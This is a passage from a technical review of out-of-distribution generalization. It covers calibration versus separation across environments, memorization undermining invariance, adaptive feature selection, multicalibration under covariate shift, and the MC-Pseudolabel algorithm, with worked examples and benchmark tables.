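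Real base rates can differ even more. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. At those rates, such a shadow would mean an 82% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 10% at NIH.

Wald and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming a causal graph with no arrow from the environment to the label. Base rates can still differ in this graph, but only through causes that the model can observe. Suppose people with a certain exposure have a 60% risk of illness and everyone else has a 5% risk. If 9 in 11 patients at the first hospital had the exposure and 1 in 11 at the second, the illness rates would be exactly 50% and 10%. A model that uses the exposure and the shadow can be calibrated in both hospitals. For instance, a patient with both has a 93% chance of illness at either hospital. The best remedy is therefore to add the missing causes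 to the model's inputs, if the data include them.

When the illness is more common in one place for unknown reasons, a condition that fairness researchers call separation is more suitable than calibration. Separation requires the output to be independent of the environment given the label, so ill patients should get the same distribution of outputs in every hospital, and so should healthy ones. The condition behind calibration, which they call sufficiency, requires the label to be independent of the environment given the output. A model that uses only the shadow satisfies separation at any illness rate. Liu and colleagues connect separation with label shift, using the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when the disease is rare and used after it has become common.

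Requiring separation leads to the opposite mistake when a feature is a cause of the outcome. In the example above, 98% of ill patients at the first hospital had the exposure, compared with 55% at the second. A separation test would reject the exposure as unstable, although exposed patients have a 60% risk of illness at both hospitals. The right condition therefore depends on what changes between environments.

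| What differs between hospitals | Example | Calibration in every hospital | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the causes are | Smoking | Suitable if the model includes the causes | Rejects the causes |
| How common the illness is, for unrecorded reasons | An epidemic | Rejects stable symptoms | Suitable for stable symptoms |
| Only how a spurious symptom relates to the illness | Tags on X-rays | Suitable | Suitable |

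A model can't usually satisfy both conditions. Let $\pi_e$ be the share of ill patients in hospital $e$. Under separation, the average output is the same in every hospital for ill patients ($m_1$) and for healthy patients ($m_0$). Under calibration, the average output over all patients is $\pi_e$, so

$$\pi_e m_1 + (1-\pi_e)m_0 = \pi_e, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi_e(1-m_1) = (1-\pi_e)m_0.$$

If $\pi_e$ differs between hospitals, this can hold in all of them only when $m_1 = 1$ and $m_0 = 0$, which means perfect prediction.

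This conflict became a public dispute over a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. As Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt recount, journalists at ProPublica found different false positive rates for white and black defendants, and the company behind the score replied that it was calibrated by race. Liu et al. also prove a lower bound on how far a model departs from separation. The bound grows with the difference in base rates and with label noise, and it shrinks as the model's excess error grows. A nearly optimal model must therefore clearly violate separation when base rates differ.

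A compromise is to give every training hospital the same base rate before checking calibration. In the hospital where 10% are ill, we could give each ill patient a weight of 5 and each healthy patient a weight of 5/9. Of 1,000 patients there, 90 ill and 90 healthy ones have a shadow. After weighting, they count as 450 and 50, so 90% of patients with a shadow are ill there too, and the check accepts this stable symptom. But the exposure would now fail the check, because its apparent risk would be 60% at the first hospital and 93% at the second.

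A new hospital also needs its own base rate of illness, $\pi$, to turn the output into a correct probability. If the shadow is equally reliable there, the hospital can estimate $\pi$ without labels. The share of patients with a shadow is $0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)$, so a hospital that finds shadows on 34% of its X-rays has a base rate of about 30%.

### Memorized training data

A network that has memorized its training data looks calibrated in every training environment, even if it isn't completely certain. If each output is within 0.01 of its label, the kernel penalty is at most 0.0001 in each environment. The same network might be 99% confident about new patients at two of the training hospitals but right about only 90% of them at one and 80% at the other, and checking its calibration on the training data would not reveal this.

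In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald and colleagues trace how this ruins invariance in the two-environment model described earlier. Each case there is a vector equal to $y(\mu_c + \theta\mu_s)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Here $y$ is the label (−1 or 1), $\mu_c$ is the stable signal and $\mu_s$ is the spurious signal, at a right angle to it. The number $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1 and depends on the environment. A classifier with weights $w$ has the error rate

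$$Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle + \theta\,\langle w,\mu_s\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. If the weights pick up at least as much of the spurious signal as of the stable one, the error rate is at least 50% when $\theta = -1$.

The proof shows that, under the theorem's conditions, a rule that separates the training data by a margin almost certainly has such weights.

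1. With far more features than cases, the directions of the two signals are unknown except through the training data. Any part of $w$ that is not a combination of the training cases is almost certainly close to a right angle with both signals, so it has hardly any effect on the errors. We can therefore treat $w$ as a weighted sum of training cases.
2. To separate the data by a margin, this sum must give substantial weight to cases from the first environment, where $\theta = 1$. Each of them contains the full spurious signal, and these contributions add up while the noise largely does not.

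The result is strongest when one environment has few cases or the margin is large, because it can then hold even if the stable and spurious signals are about equally strong. With balanced data and a small margin, it requires the stable signal to be sufficiently weaker than the spurious one. The full theorem also assumes that the number of features is at least proportional to the square of the number of cases. Because this is a lot of features, the theorem is better evidence that memorization can ruin invariance than that it always does.

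The theorem is about error in the worst environment, and Wald and colleagues connect it to calibration only within this model. With unlimited data, equal losses and equal distributions of the score given the label each require the weights to ignore $\mu_s$, as calibration does. They conclude that a classifier of the kind in the theorem would fail these criteria too. They don't test a calibration penalty, and the equivalence may not hold for other data.

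When a linear classifier can separate the data and IRMv1 uses the logistic loss, its solutions approach the classifier with the largest margin as the penalty on the size of the weights goes to zero. The gradient penalty in IRMv1 shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, so IRMv1 favours the large margins that are risky according to the theorem.

The two-stage remedy can remove the spurious signal by combining one classifier per environment, using two weights learned on other data. For example, suppose $\theta$ is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Apart from noise, the two classifiers are $\mu_c + \mu_s$ and $\mu_c + 0.5\mu_s$. Subtracting half of the first from the second leaves $0.5\mu_c$. Requiring equal average scores for ill patients picks out this combination. This requirement is a version of the fairness criterion called equal opportunity.

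Wald and colleagues also tried the approach on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. They wanted a model that missed waterbirds equally often on both backgrounds. They trained linear classifiers on 50 to 2,500 random features computed from the output of a fixed image network, and added a penalty on the difference between backgrounds. With one-stage training, the penalty reduced the gap in missed waterbirds until the model had about 1,000 features. With more features than that, the model fitted all 4,795 training images and the penalty stopped working. With two-stage training, the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

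The 20% reduction is modest, and the experiment differs from the algorithm in the proof. Because the training set has so few images of waterbirds on land, the team used all the training images in both stages instead of keeping half for the second.

Held-out data help only if the model doesn't memorize them too. The new layers that Wald and colleagues trained with CLOvE are far more flexible than two combination weights. If these layers also fit the held-out images perfectly, the penalty again stops having an effect.

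### The cost of discarding useful features

Removing a spurious feature is a mistake if the new environment resembles the old ones. In the two-feature example, the digit rule is ten points less accurate than following colour wherever colour stays as reliable as in the pooled training data. If a user expects either an environment like the training pool or one where colour is 10% reliable, following colour has the higher expected accuracy when the first is more than about 87% likely. A hospital buying a model may well be that confident that next year's patients will resemble the training data, but it probably isn't if it wants to use the model in another country.

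Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain why spurious features are so often useful in practice. Usually we observe only some of the causes of an outcome, and other features can serve as proxies for the missing ones. In their example, two causes $C_1$ and $C_2$ determine the outcome, but only $C_2$ and a third feature $X$ are visible:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X.$$

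All four variables on the right have variance 1. $X$ does not cause $Y$, but together with $C_2$ it reveals something about $C_1$. The best prediction from $C_2$ alone has a squared error of 2, and adding $X$ lowers it to 1.5. If a new environment adds noise of variance $v$ to $X$, the error of the predictor that uses both rises to $1.5 + v/4$, which is still lower than the error without $X$ as long as $v$ is below 2.

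If the average of $C_1$ differs between environments, no selection of the visible features has a stable relation to $Y$. Methods that require invariance then have no features to use, so they predict the average of $Y$. Multi-domain calibration also has this problem, because a hidden cause that varies between environments acts like a causal arrow from the environment to the label.

Zuo and Wang propose to decide separately for each new environment which features to use. Their method learns this decision from the training environments.

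1. Fit one predictor for every candidate set of features, using the pooled data.
2. For each training environment, measure the error of every predictor and summarize the inputs, for example by their means, spreads and correlations.
3. Learn a rule that chooses a predictor from the summary so that the average error is low.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled inputs and apply the rule.

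In the example, extra noise in $X$ increases its variance relative to that of $C_2$, so the rule can learn to drop $X$ when this happens. Zuo and Wang prove that, with enough environments and enough data in each, the learned rule does nearly as well as the best rule of its kind. But they assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, so the proof doesn't cover a hospital unlike any in training. Some training environments must also disrupt the proxy, or the method can't learn when to drop it.

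They tested the method on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather measurements as features and each of 730 days as an environment. The table gives the mean squared error on held-out days.

| Method | What it does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | Keeps only features with an invariant relation to the outcome | 47.44 |
| Least squares | Uses all four features | 35.08 |
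| Zuo and Wang's method | Chooses features for each day | 33.78 |
| Contextual predictor | Adjusts every coefficient to the day | 30.37 |

Invariant causal prediction found no acceptable set of features and predicted the average, so its error was 35% higher than that of least squares. This suggests that any strict invariance requirement could have the same problem, although the experiment did not include calibration. The adaptive method improved on least squares by less than 4%. The contextual predictor, which uses the same summaries more freely, did much better.

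That freedom can also make predictions worse. When predicting income from census data, with each state as an environment, the adaptive method had an error of 0.6140 and least squares 0.6165, a small difference compared with the variation between test sets. The contextual predictor had an error of 0.6134 with a learned summary of the inputs but 1.1792 with a fixed summary, mainly because it did extremely poorly on Alaska, whose summary lay far outside the range of the training states. Choosing among fixed predictors limits such errors, since the result can be only about as bad as the worst of those predictors.

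Unlabelled data can't always determine whether a predictor should use $X$. Suppose a new environment increases the variance of $X$ by 8. If the extra variation is noise in $X$ itself, the predictor with $X$ has an error of 3.5 and the predictor that uses $C_2$ alone has an error of 2. If the extra variation comes from the hidden cause $C_1$, the errors are 3.5 and 10. The visible features have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so no method that uses only those features can determine whether to keep $X$. A small number of labelled examples from the new environment could settle it, because the error of the predictor that uses $C_2$ alone is very different in the two cases.

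## What changes when calibration is required on many overlapping groups?

Patients can be grouped in many ways besides by hospital. In *Multicalibration* (2018), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed that a model should be calibrated on a large family of overlapping groups at once, such as women, smokers and people over 70. Their aim was fairness to groups too small to affect a model's overall calibration, but researchers have since used the same condition to prepare models for new populations.

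Let $h(X)$ be 1 if a patient belongs to a group and 0 otherwise. A model $f$ is multicalibrated on a family $\mathcal{H}$ of such group functions if, for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ and every output $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f(X))\,h(X) \mid f(X) = p] = 0.$$

If $h$ is 1 for everyone, this is ordinary calibration. Group functions can also take other values, which act as weights. For example, a function that is 2 for smokers and 1 for everyone else counts each smoker twice.

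Multi-domain calibration is the special case in which the groups are the environments. If $h$ is 1 for cases from environment $e$ and 0 for the rest, the left side becomes

$$P(E = e \mid f(X) = p)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = p,\ E = e] - p\bigr),$$

which is zero exactly when the output $p$ is correct in that environment or never occurs there. But a patient's record may not reveal which hospital it came from, whereas the groups in the original definition depend only on the inputs.

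The best predictor on the pooled data, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, is multicalibrated on every family of input-based groups, because its errors average to zero at each input. Requiring calibration on such groups therefore never forces a model to drop a feature, but it does exclude useless models. In the two-feature example, a model that always predicts 0.5 is calibrated in both training environments but not on the group whose digit indicates 1, where the label rate is 0.75. Gopalan and Hu note that multicalibration on a rich enough family implies a low loss.

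### New patients with the same risks

Suppose a model moves to a hospital with older patients, but patients with identical records have the same risk as before. Only the distribution of the inputs changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. Let $w(x)$ be the density ratio, meaning how much more common the input $x$ is in the new hospital than in the old one. Weighting the old cases by $w$ makes them resemble the new ones, so

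$$P_{\text{new}}(f = p)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y \mid f = p] - p\bigr) = P_{\text{old}}(f = p)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(X)(Y - p) \mid f = p].$$

The right side contains the multicalibration test with $h = w$. If the family of group functions includes $w$, the right side is zero, and the model is calibrated in the new hospital too.

For example, suppose half of the old hospital's patients are young, with a 10% risk of illness, and half are old, with a 50% risk. A model that outputs 0.3 for everyone is calibrated there. In the new hospital, 80% of patients are old, so the illness rate is 42% and the model is 12 percentage points too low. The density ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for young patients and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for old ones. The test on the old hospital's data gives

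$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times (0.1 - 0.3) + 0.5 \times 1.6 \times (0.5 - 0.3) = 0.12,$$

which is exactly the error in the new hospital. A model calibrated on both age groups has to output 0.1 and 0.5, and it stays calibrated for any mix of ages.

The family of groups has to include any group whose proportion shifts. Suppose half of the young patients smoke, and the risk is 15% for smokers and 5% for non-smokers. If 80% of the new hospital's young patients smoke, their illness rate is 13%, and the output of 0.1 is wrong again. To be safe against this shift, the model also needs to be calibrated on smokers.

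Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) used this connection in *Universal adaptability* to estimate averages, such as the illness rate in a new population. In the standard method, propensity score reweighting, an analyst fits a model that predicts whether a patient belongs to the old or the new population, and uses it to weight the old patients, whose labels are known. The analyst must fit a new model for every new population. Kim and colleagues instead train one model on the old data and average its predictions over each new population. They call the model universally adaptable if its error is never much larger than that of the best propensity score in a chosen class.

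Their main result needs only a weaker condition, multiaccuracy, which requires the errors in each group to average to zero overall, but not necessarily at each output value. This is enough because the error in the estimated average is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(X)(Y - f(X))]$, which doesn't depend on which patients share an output. A boosting algorithm enforces the condition by repeatedly finding a group whose predictions are wrong on average and correcting them.

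Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, prove a guarantee for individual predictions under covariate shift: a model's squared error is within $3\gamma$ of the best possible if the family of groups is rich enough and the model is multicalibrated closely enough. For a model with $m$ possible outputs, the squared calibration error must be at most $\gamma^6/(256m^2)$ on every group function of limited size. With ten outputs and $\gamma = 0.01$, that is about $4 \times 10^{-17}$, which is far too small to check on real data. The theorem explains why multicalibration helps under covariate shift, but it can't be used to certify an actual model.

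*HappyMap* (2023) extends the idea to predictions and their uncertainty, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) extends it to treatment effects. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that multicalibration transfers under covariate shift. It also reports that multicalibrated predictors match and often beat propensity reweighting, citing Kim and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Ye and Li. All of this work assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same.

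Ordinary training may already provide much of the benefit. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) tested models from decision trees to fine-tuned language models on tables, images and text. Models that were well calibrated after training also tended to be fairly well calibrated on the groups. Further adjustment after training helped mainly with badly calibrated models and with large vision and language models. This agrees with Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt's bound, under which a nearly optimal model is close to calibrated on any groups that can be identified from its inputs.

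### Groups that depend on the label

Groups defined by the inputs do not protect against a spurious feature. In the two-feature example, ERM's predictor gives each of the four inputs a different output, equal to that input's label rate in the pooled data. It is therefore multicalibrated on every group defined by digit and colour, yet its test accuracy is 10%.

The covariate shift argument fails here because the density ratio depends on the label. Colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled data, so matching cases need a weight of 0.90/0.85 to represent the environment where colour is 90% reliable. The table gives all the weights.

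| | Colour 90% reliable | Colour 80% reliable | Test, colour 10% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the label | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Colour does not match | 0.67 | 1.33 | 6.00 |

Wu and colleagues therefore let group functions depend on the inputs and the label together. For each training environment they use the density ratio

$$h_e(x,y) = \frac{p_e(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)},$$

where $S$ is the pooled data. Testing calibration on the pooled data with this weight is the same as testing it in environment $e$. When digit and colour both indicate 1, for instance, the pooled label rate is 94.4%, and the weights from the first column turn it into 96.4%, the true rate in that environment. ERM's predictor fails this test. The digit rule passes because, once we know the digit, whether the colour matches tells us nothing about the label.

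They also prove that the group functions on which a given predictor is multicalibrated form a linear space, so the predictor is also multicalibrated on any weighted sum of them. The test environment's weights are a weighted sum of the two training columns. This restates the earlier argument about weighted sums of environments and has the same limit, so the new definition doesn't reduce the number of environments needed.

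A family can also be too large for any model to satisfy. Suppose it contains both the constant 1 and the label itself, $h(x,y) = y$. The constant requires $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f] = f$, and the label requires $\mathbb{E}[Y^2 \mid f] = f\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f] = f^2$. The variance of $Y$ given $f$ is then zero, so the model would have to predict every label perfectly. A solution always exists when groups depend only on the input, but may not exist when they can also depend on the label.

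### The equivalence with invariance

Wu and colleagues connect this extended multicalibration to invariant risk minimization under the following conditions.

- Labels lie between 0 and 1, and squared error is the loss.
- The pooled data are a mixture of the training environments, each with a positive share.
- The family consists of the density ratios $h_e$ of these environments.
- The predictor is $g(\Phi(X))$, where $\Phi$ is a representation of the inputs.

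If $g$ is one-to-one and the predictor's average squared calibration error is at most $\alpha$ on every $h_e$, then no other function of $\Phi$ can lower the squared error in any training environment by more than $2\sqrt{\alpha}$. Conversely, if no function of $\Phi$ can lower the squared error by more than $\alpha$ in any training environment, then the predictor's squared calibration error on every $h_e$ is at most $\sqrt{\alpha/D}$, where $D$ is the smallest environment's share of the data.

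The one-to-one condition excludes representations containing information that $g$ does not use. If $\Phi$ were the whole patient record and $g$ used only age, the model could be calibrated everywhere, but another function of the record might still do much better in one hospital.

For $\alpha = 0$ this is the result of Wald and colleagues that calibration in every environment amounts to invariance. The new part is that near-calibration implies near-invariance, though the bound is loose. In the example with two hospitals and an output of 0.9, both calibration errors are 5 percentage points, so $\alpha = 0.0025$ and the bound is 0.10. Relabelling the output could gain at most $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ in either hospital, which is one fortieth of the bound.

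Wu and colleagues present the sufficiency of multicalibration on a single pooled distribution for invariance as an advantage. The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the density ratios contain the information about the separate environments. The weakness also remains when inputs reveal their environment, because $h_e$ then depends only on the inputs.

### MC-Pseudolabel, step by step

Wu and colleagues also propose an algorithm, MC-Pseudolabel, which replaces the calibration penalty with a series of regressions. It uses the identity $h_e(x,y) = P(e \mid x,y)/P(e)$, so a classifier that predicts a case's environment from its inputs and label can supply the group functions.

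1. Train that environment classifier.
2. Take a model trained by ERM and round its outputs, which sorts the cases into bins.
3. In each bin, fit a linear regression of the label on the environment probabilities. Its fitted values are the pseudolabels.
4. Retrain the model to predict the pseudolabels from the inputs alone.
5. Go back to rounding and repeat. Stop when the gap between the model's squared error and that of the regressions no longer shrinks.

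If the model is calibrated in every environment, the environment probabilities can't improve on its output in any bin, and the gap is zero apart from rounding. Wu and colleagues prove that a small gap also guarantees approximate multicalibration, so a user can check the result on the training data.

The earlier regression example, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, shows how the algorithm removes a spurious feature. If $X_1$ and both noise terms have variance 1, the best predictor is $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$. The group functions are a constant and $Y - X_2$, which Wu and colleagues use to show that the best predictor can fail while $X_1$ alone passes. When $X_2$ is far above $Y$, the predictor is too high, and the regression in each bin detects this. With unlimited data and very narrow bins, the pseudolabel is $1.2f - 0.6(X_2 - Y)$. Much of the noise in $X_2$ is gone from the pseudolabel,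 so $X_2$ is less useful for predicting it than for predicting $Y$. Repeating the calculation gives these weights.

| Retraining rounds | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.03 |

The weights approach 1 and 0, so the model ends up using only $X_1$. Dropping $X_2$ doubles its squared error on the training data from 0.5 to 1. Wu and colleagues prove, for Gaussian data only, that the algorithm converges in this way at a geometric rate when the group functions are linear and chosen to match the stable features.

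Wu and colleagues simulated data with nine causal features and one spurious feature, whose coefficient was 1.25 and 0.75 in the two training environments and −1 at test. For most of the competing methods, test error followed a U-shaped curve as the method's settings varied, with the lowest point at a different setting for each method. MC-Pseudolabel had no such setting to tune, and its error was about as low as the others' best.

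### Results on incomes, satellite images and ships

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on three real regression tasks. ACSIncome uses US census data to predict personal income, with occupations as environments. PovertyMap differs from the version Wald and colleagues used. Here its environments are urban and rural areas, and the score is the lower of the two correlations between predicted and actual wealth in unseen countries. Wu and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each method and chose among them either by average performance on held-out data from the training environments or by performance on data from the test distribution. The table shows average results for some of the methods, with standard errors in brackets. Lower is better for the income error, and higher is better for the wealth correlation.

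| Method | Income error, chosen on training environments | Income error, chosen on test distribution | Wealth correlation, chosen on training environments | Wealth correlation, chosen on test distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.487 (0.009) | 0.452 (0.012) | 0.48 (0.06) | 0.49 (0.07) |
| IRM | 0.466 (0.002) | 0.465 (0.002) | 0.38 (0.07) | 0.45 (0.08) |
| CLOvE | 0.455 (0.005) | 0.450 (0.005) | 0.46 (0.09) | 0.51 (0.06) |
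| Fishr | 0.458 (0.006) | 0.450 (0.008) | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.43 (0.08) |
| GroupDRO | 0.481 (0.035) | 0.433 (0.013) | 0.38 (0.15) | 0.42 (0.12) |
| MC-Pseudolabel | 0.428 (0.009) | 0.411 (0.011) | 0.50 (0.06) | 0.50 (0.06) |

The income result is fairly convincing. An ERM model trained on the test distribution had an error of 0.332. With settings chosen on the training environments, MC-Pseudolabel closes 38% of the gap between ordinary ERM and that model, compared with 21% for CLOvE, the next best method. The two methods differ by about 2.6 standard errors, although this estimate comes from three repetitions. The occupations also had similar average incomes, so different base rates are largely not a problem here.

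On PovertyMap, the gain over ERM is 0.02 with standard errors of 0.06. The theory would predict a small effect here, because a satellite image nearly always shows whether an area is urban. The label therefore adds little to the environment classifier, and the groups are in effect defined by the input alone.

The third task, VesselPower, is to predict a merchant ship's power consumption from navigation and weather data. It has no environment labels, so Wu and colleagues use the squared error of a simple model as a group function, assuming that cases with a large error probably belong to a neglected minority. MC-Pseudolabel had an average test error of 1.61, compared with 1.92 for ERM and 1.69 for the two best alternatives. The standard errors are about 0.2, so these differences could be due to chance. Across settings and random seeds, error on held-out data from the training distribution explained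 96% of the variation in MC-Pseudolabel's test error but only 50% of the variation in ERM's. If this holds on other tasks, users could choose among MC-Pseudolabel models by ordinary validation.

### Compared with a penalty for each environment

MC-Pseudolabel needs no penalty weight or kernel, so it avoids the choice that made CLOvE's results erratic. On PovertyMap, CLOvE scored 0.51 when Wu and colleagues chose its weight on the test distribution and 0.46 when they chose it on the training environments, while MC-Pseudolabel scored 0.50 both ways. The comparison may somewhat understate how well the penalties perform. Wu and colleagues drew the weights from the range 0.001 to 100, and CLOvE needed a weight above 100 in some earlier experiments. Wu and colleagues must also have adapted CLOvE to numerical labels.

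The algorithm also requires choices, although they are fixed in advance. It depends on an accurate environment classifier and on the bins. Wu and colleagues start with ten bins and add more as long as 90% of the cases are in bins of at least 30. Their analysis of running time implies that they apply this procedure to neural networks batch by batch. The PovertyMap batches contained 32 to 128 images, so each of ten bins would have held 3 to 13 images on average, too few for a reliable regression. Unlike isotonic regression or temperature scaling, the method retrains the whole model in every round, although Wu and colleagues call it post-processing. The regressions add little to the running time because each covers few cases and they can run in parallel.

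Most problems in this field involve predicting a class, such as ill or healthy, but Wu and colleagues leave classification to future work. The two-feature example suggests that the extension won't be simple. ERM's predictor puts each of the four inputs in its own bin. In the bin where digit and colour both indicate 1, the colour is right if the label is 1 and wrong if it is 0. The probability that the case comes from the environment with 90% reliable colour is therefore 53% if the label is 1 and 33% if it is 0. The regression can recover the label from this probability, so it fits perfectly, and the same happens in the other three bins. The pseudolabels are identical to the original labels, so retraining returns ERM's predictor unchanged.

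The algorithm therefore stops at a predictor with 10% test accuracy, even though the digit rule satisfies every condition. A user could still notice the problem from the gap, which stays at 0.109, equal to ERM's entire squared error. The gap would be zero for the digit rule.
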